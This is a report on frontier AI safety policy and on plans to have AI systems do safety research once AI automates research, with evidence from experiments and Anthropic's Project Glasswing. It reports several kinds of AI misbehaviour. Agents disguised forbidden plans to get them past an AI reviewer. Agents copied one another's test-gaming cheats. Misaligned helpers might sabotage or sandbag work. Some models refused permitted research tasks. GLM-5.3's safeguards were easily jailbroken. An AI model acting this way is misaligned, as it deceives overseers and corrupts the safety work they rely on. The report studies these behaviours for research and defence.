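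Anthropic had less success with its goal concerning Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. It kept the document up to date, measured its models against it, and used studies of their internal workings in its assessments. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective, keeping only a promise to update the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

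Anthropic's roadmap has dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but none for alignment. It has worked best where staff could tell when they had finished. A company can count jailbreaks and list equipment, but it has no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Risk Reports

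The other new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, unlike a system card, which describes one model at its release. It also covers any internal models that pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must state in the report whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the justification depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

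This brings internal use under the policy, but mostly by requiring Anthropic to explain it. Anthropic may start using a new model internally before it finishes assessing the model's alignment, as long as it finishes within a reasonable time. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it.

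Anthropic has allowed some review before it was compulsory, and this showed that the company was closer to a threshold than readers of its public report could have known. The August 2026 report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two, which would keep the company below the threshold. METR, which saw the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

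### The threshold that came before the deadlines

In its roadmap, Anthropic said that AI systems might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026 it told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had already met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

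Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. The policy allows both, because a doubling of progress counts if Anthropic either observes it or expects it. Acting on an expectation gives more warning than waiting for test scores, which reflect research that is already finished. On 2 November, Anthropic added to the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

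Even so, the warning came before several preparations were complete. Central monitoring of internal development, a large part of Anthropic's plan for this threshold, was not due until 1 January 2027, and the broad security improvements were not due until July. Anthropic had retired its alignment goal three weeks before the announcement. It may still finish the monitoring before the models it expects are built, but the filing does not identify those models or give a date for them.

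The policy rewrite probably made the announcement easier. Under the old rules, announcing that the threshold had been crossed would have obliged Anthropic to have much stronger safeguards or stop. Under the new rules, the company could announce it and continue to assess the implications. This supports the argument about incentives, but it also shows that crossing a threshold now has few automatic consequences.

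Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly to give risk prevention time to catch up. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

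The pause partly addresses the critics' fear that Anthropic would no longer hold models back. It does not restore the old commitment, since the company chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the decision came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the pause did not immediately drive investors away.

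### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development. The development requirement began to matter in practice when GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI can still release a model with this rating if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

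Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. Requiring a review only for release would miss much of the danger from such a model, because a company could use it to develop a more capable successor without releasing either.

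G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the most direct rule about timing. Its framework requires the company to have the safeguards for a threshold in place before a model reaches it. G42 must pause development of the model if the necessary security isn't ready, and restrict its release if the protections against misuse aren't ready. This rule is close to Anthropic's original policy, and it is easier for a company to accept when its models are further from the threshold.

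### Scoring the frameworks

The fullest comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

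The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
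| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

A hypothetical company that copied the best current promise on each criterion (last column) would score three times the median. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. For instance, most of the twelve companies do not mention an executive specifically responsible for risk. Better risk analysis may have to wait for methods that researchers are still developing.

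Several of the low scores are for preparation itself. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, they mostly describe open research directions. Almost none commit to looking for kinds of danger they have not already listed. A company can therefore keep every promise in its framework and still reach a threshold without the research it needs.

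The scores measure companies' documents and are weak evidence of their conduct. A company with good habits and a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta ranked slightly above Google DeepMind here, but an earlier assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. That assessment also considered the companies' wider practices. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it does not reflect the removal of the pause or the addition of roadmaps and Risk Reports.

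### What state law adds

California's SB 53 turned the frameworks from voluntary promises into legal documents. A large developer's framework must also cover the internal use of its models, and the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Phrases such as "as appropriate" make a violation hard to prove.

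New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

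Audits could address the main weakness of the scoring study, which could not show whether a company with a well-written document was also well run. But a law that holds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, so missing a date on its roadmap would not obviously break the law.

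## Leaving the research to AI systems after the threshold

Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research before it had finished preparing. A developer in that position has to do the remaining preparation in a research sprint, and the leading developers expect their AI systems to do much of it. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing part in making later AI safe.

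### Crunch time

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period that begins when AI systems have automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading company. Progress that would have taken people ten or twenty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She thinks the world might by default have about 12 months before AI became too powerful for anyone to control. The systems available at the start would be much less dangerous but could already do a great deal of research. She wants companies to move as much of this AI labour as possible from building more capable models to protecting people against them.

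Some of the AI systems would work on aligning themselves and their successors. Others would look for flaws in power grids and weapons systems and patch them before attackers with similar AI found them. In biodefence, AI systems could help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and produce protective equipment, perhaps with robots. Cotra would also like AI to help governments find compromises they could all accept.

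Many people who worry about AI dismiss this plan because it expects the source of the problem to solve it. Cotra replies that societies have often used a technology to deal with the problems it creates. Police use cars as criminals do, and people use computers both to break into systems and to watch for break-ins. She concedes that AI leaves much less time to adjust. The plan is more plausible if each generation of AI only has to make the next one safe, because the gap between them may be small.

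A sprint can only work if there is a period when AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but still controllable. Cotra says this window has to last at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown, and people have to notice when it opens. If AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, there would be no time to organise a sprint. METR's opinion on Anthropic's July 2026 models took almost four months to appear, and a delay that long would use up nearly a third of a 12-month window.

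Cotra thinks 12 months is too short for the transition and would rather spread it over ten years or more. A pause could allow more time, but about 1,300 employees of AI companies say, in a statement reprinted in Clark's *Import AI 467*, that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole industry.

### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

OpenAI adopted a version of this strategy in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

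The team first had to make sure that the automated researcher was aligned. It planned to use AI to help people judge work that they could not easily evaluate, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received it, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Executives repeatedly turned down requests for more chips, although the team's total never came close to the promised amount. One person said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and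 most of the total in the fourth. The promised amount would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company acquired more.

The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work there, and Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more computing power. One of them said the shortage had begun well before the vote. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that the company would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones.

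OpenAI still plans to build an automated researcher and now aims to have it by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team was supposed to have finished its work. The 2023 plan was for a system that would do alignment research, whereas the current goal is a system for AI research in general. The amount of safety work it does will depend on what the company assigns to it.

### What automated researchers can do now

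The most encouraging evidence for a sprint comes from faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model whose weights are public.

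Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores so that a method earned nothing unless it improved every score. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum before trying again. They never saw the test questions, and their instructions did not mention an extra benchmark that the researchers held back to check whether the improvement was general.

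Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' cost advantage is clearer, since running one cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150. Starting the agents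 from a human idea did not affect their results.

The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check was weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for drops of that size to disqualify a method.

Another experiment was closer to a real sprint, in which a model would have to help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on them scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

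AI agents' success in an experiment may not carry over to a company's own products. In spring 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and compared their results with those of two of its researchers, who had spent seven days on the problem. The Decoder reported that nine agents beat the researchers, but that the gains disappeared in production.

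Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and rented chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

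The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the hypotheses too readily and settled for weak negative findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents mostly responded to the reviewer by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

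Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But when the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures recurred. Several stronger models have come out since.

Newer models are improving quickly at choosing experiments, a skill the agents lacked. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent carried out the work for everyone. They had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used that computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95 per cent confidence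 interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months.

These problems had a clear score too. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either. Evidently, researchers can make progress on such problems by combining and adapting known methods, but nobody knows whether that would be enough for alignment.

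A sprint launched today would therefore work best on faults that people already know how to measure. Each good benchmark people build before the threshold adds to what agents can fix after it.

### Whether companies would redirect the labour

Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies never really carry it out. They say they will use AI for safety, but don't say how much of their AI labour they will move to it, and they will be under intense pressure from competitors at the time. She imagines a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able people, of whom only 100 work on safety.

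In one year, those 100 would still put in as much working time as the 25 members of the Superalignment team would have in four. But the other 99,900 would spend the year making models more capable, and the safety work would have to keep up with their progress. If the company moved half of its AI workers to safety, they would put in as much working time in less than a day as the 100 would in a year.

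In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that companies could agree to spend half of their computing power on safety, so that none of them would fall behind. Cotra expected such a contract to run into antitrust law. A government could impose a minimum share instead, but its inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. Companies could exploit any vagueness in the definition, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

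### Helpers that may be misaligned

A misaligned AI system might do bad work on purpose. The risk is obvious in alignment research, since a system with hidden aims would not want people to discover them. Cotra thinks the risk is just as great in the rest of the sprint. A system that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence, and to give bad advice to anyone who might otherwise realise that it was misaligned.

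Cotra's answer is partly AI control, which means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that people can use their work without assuming that they are aligned. She is fairly optimistic that this will work on early systems that are not yet vastly more intelligent than people. But checking everything limits the speed of the sprint, and if people stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. If control fails, Cotra hopes that companies would have to make this public and that governments would then slow development. People would have to do the safety research without help from AI.

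The fellowship study gives a small example of what monitors would have to catch. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most of these cases an agent retrained the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI model that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so this success does not show that the same monitoring would catch a system that was.

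### Results that are hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could convince people that a dangerous model is safe through ordinary mistakes, without any sabotage. Developers cannot measure an advanced model's alignment directly, because they can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real model. People are likely to make systematic errors in these judgements.

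If developers reward AI systems for research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. Later experiments expose errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment, the errors might lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds them.

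More evidence helps less than it seems to when it all shares a weakness. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and ten research papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless as evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent. AI researchers trained on the same data could easily produce papers that share a weakness, and produce them too fast for anyone to find it.

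People also find it hard to agree about the quality of safety research. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed about which was better. Even so, it estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, one of which is that developers could train AI systems on related tasks that are easier to mark and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a system might get better at designing honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But people would need some way of judging the new tests to confirm that the system had improved.

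The other remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people supervise work that they could not judge alone. Two AI systems might debate a claim until they reach a single point of disagreement that a person can settle. But some of those points will still require difficult judgement, and existing methods offer no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

The fellowship study mostly avoids this problem because it uses benchmarks to judge whether a method works. Its researchers accept that the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, and another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). A developer could reasonably leave a fault to the sprint if it has several good tests for that fault. The argument that the whole model is safe depends much more on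 human judgement, so people should work on that argument before the threshold.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A sprint would probably use many agents that learn from one another's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from their sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the safety gap instead of 23.3 per cent, although each figure comes from a single run. Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. Anthropic describes another study in which teams of agents found more effective solutions than single agents but were less aligned.

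Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how this happens. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past it. An honest agent could report the fault or hand in correct code that failed. These results come from several of the experiments:

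| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, followed by the same warning | 20% |

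Catching a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. In a sprint, one agent might find a way to score well on a flawed safety benchmark without making the model safer, and the others might copy the method until most of the research relied on it.

The experiments also suggest some precautions. Warnings work much better before the system has accepted a cheat. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Replacing an agent with a new one also helps. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent for agents that had not seen a cheat.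 A company could therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record and regularly replace its agents.

The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. His own tasks were all programming problems, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself.

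### Abilities that arrive in the wrong order

AI might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra imagines systems that can do little except help later models learn more efficiently. A company could spend six months or a year knowing that crunch time had begun, with no AI able to help with safety. Its narrow systems might then discover a training method that quickly produced a general and very dangerous system. A similar problem would arise if a specialised model learned to design viruses before any model understood medicine and society well enough to plan a defence.

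Cotra thinks this is less likely to stop technical safety work, much of which closely resembles other AI research. When she gave the interview, safety researchers she knew were already getting large speed-ups from AI. If models were still weak at negotiation or policy, companies could have AI systems work on improving those skills, but that would use up part of the window.

Alignment research could also fall behind because its experiments take longer. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Theoretical work also has steps that must be done in sequence, and extra labour does little to shorten them.

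### Slow decisions and limited access

A company might spend much of the window debating whether the window had opened. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy, where she worked, a junior employee would usually find a possible grant and persuade a manager, who would persuade someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. She doubted that anyone would want to spend a billion dollars on AI labour that way, but did not know what process should replace it. Wiblin thought donors would hesitate for a long time, because they could spend $10 billion on a false alarm and have nothing left. Cotra expected the decision to be easier for an organisation that had already automated much of its own work, since its staff would have seen what AI could do.

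Outside organisations may also be unable to buy the help they need. A company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself, or charge a very high price for access because it could use the same chips to build a better model. Clark reports podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price.

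Cotra suggested that foundations could protect themselves against rising computing prices by buying chips, which they would rent out until they needed them, or shares in chipmakers, which would rise with those prices. A foundation would also need agreements with developers, because owning chips would not give it the right to run the best models on them. She expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another at the start of crunch time, and thought competition would keep good models on sale. The gap between the companies could widen as automated research accelerated.

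A company can also withhold a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Even when a model is released, its safeguards can hinder outside researchers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's study.

### Making a sprint more credible

Cotra doubts that a large company can suddenly change what most of its AI systems do. She would like companies to gradually raise the share of AI labour they give to safety as their models improve. A company that started at 5 per cent and doubled the share every six months would reach 40 per cent after a year and a half. Moving to 50 per cent in an emergency would then be a modest change, and the company would already have the projects and reviewers for that much work.

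The Superalignment pledge shows how exact such a schedule has to be. The schedule should give an amount for each quarter, state whether the share applies to all the company's computing power or only what it had on a certain date, and name the people who can refuse the safety team's requests. Cotra wants to know how companies divide their human labour, their use of AI models and their fine-tuning between safety and capabilities. Evaluators such as METR, which has already examined Anthropic's internal data, could check the figures.

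Companies can also rehearse the work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a research project that people finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the researchers know the answer but it isn't in the training data. In another of their exercises, one team uses an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team uses AI to help find them. A developer that ran this exercise now would learn which errors its reviewers miss and roughly how many reviewers a sprint would need.

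Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Developers can look for early signs of these faults in current models and write the tests while people still have time to check them.

Companies and funders can make most of the decision to begin in advance. A company can settle who has the authority to start a sprint, what evidence they need and which projects will lose computing power. A foundation can approve its spending in stages, so that a false alarm costs it only the first stage, and can negotiate access to models and chips before prices rise. Cotra also advises funders to keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work, and to track how much of their money pays for AI labour.

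## A sprint in practice: software security in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began a defensive sprint in software security. One of its models had become exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and the company wanted defenders to fix as many as possible before attackers got similar models. Outsiders can judge this effort more easily than most safety work, because people can usually check whether a flaw is real, and Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported.

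### What the model could do

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which also found the attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also build working attacks on many of the flaws without human guidance.

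Defenders had some warning. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, the freely shared code that many programs rely on. But the next improvement was large. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

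Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected other developers to have comparable models soon. Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, let defenders use the model in the meantime.

### Who got the head start

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

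The company promised a public report within 90 days and published its first after 45. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. In October it moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

### How long it lasted

The head start could last only until attackers had a similar model. Open-weight models limit that time, because anyone can download their weights and remove their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the gap between open and closed models "preparation time" for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with closed models on security tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released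 four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that these results did not show how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview's larger improvement.

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August. In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Barry estimates a longer lag for open-weight models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks. If that lag is counted from April, an open model would match Mythos Preview in October or November.

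The two estimates imply a head start of roughly four to seven months from the announcement, and about two months less for the organisations that joined in June. Anthropic wrote at the launch that defending the world's software might take years, so the sprint was very unlikely to finish in time. Its value depended on how many of the worst flaws defenders could fix before the head start ended.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

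Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, reported it, written a fix, released the fix and persuaded users to install it. Anthropic (2026) tracks most of these steps on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, which covers the open-source software it scans itself:

| Step | Who does the work | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | Claude | 37,966 |
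| Review it | Outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirm that it is real | Outside security firms | 6,009 |
| Report it after review | Security firms and Anthropic | 1,862 |
| Report it without review | Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledge the report | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Release a fix | Maintainers | 629 |

AI made the first step, finding flaws, much faster. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding them more than ten times as fast as before. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, the best models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

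People did most of the confirming. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it was and write a report. They had reviewed about 17 per cent of the candidates by November. Claude's own severity ratings were little help in deciding which to review first. Among published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 per cent high or critical (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

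Reporting was also slow. Anthropic had not yet reported many confirmed flaws, because it lacked the capacity. Delay wastes effort, since somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. But faster reporting would have moved the backlog to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to write fixes.

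In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests how much work this can create. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had gone through 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and nine still needed a decision.

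Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, without having to go through volunteers or a disclosure process.

AI can write fixes too, but people still have to check them carefully. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six severe and complicated flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. Their fixes often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases cannot show how well the models would fix ordinary flaws, but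 a sprint most needs to fix flaws like these six.

Releasing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive the update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this cheaply with Firefox after Mozilla had published a fix but before it shipped the fix to users. The industry customarily keeps a flaw's details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to update. This protects users less when a model can work out the details from the fix. Anthropic's dashboard does not show how many users have installed the 629 fixes.

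### A dispute over the count

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and has followed Glasswing since it began. His harshest assessment is in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in the same two months. He also questioned how Anthropic could say that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were real when it had marked more than 1,600 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

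Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's data and found that the two sides were counting different things. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Fixes had not stalled by the wider count, which had risen by about 208 from the 421 that Garrity himself noted in September.

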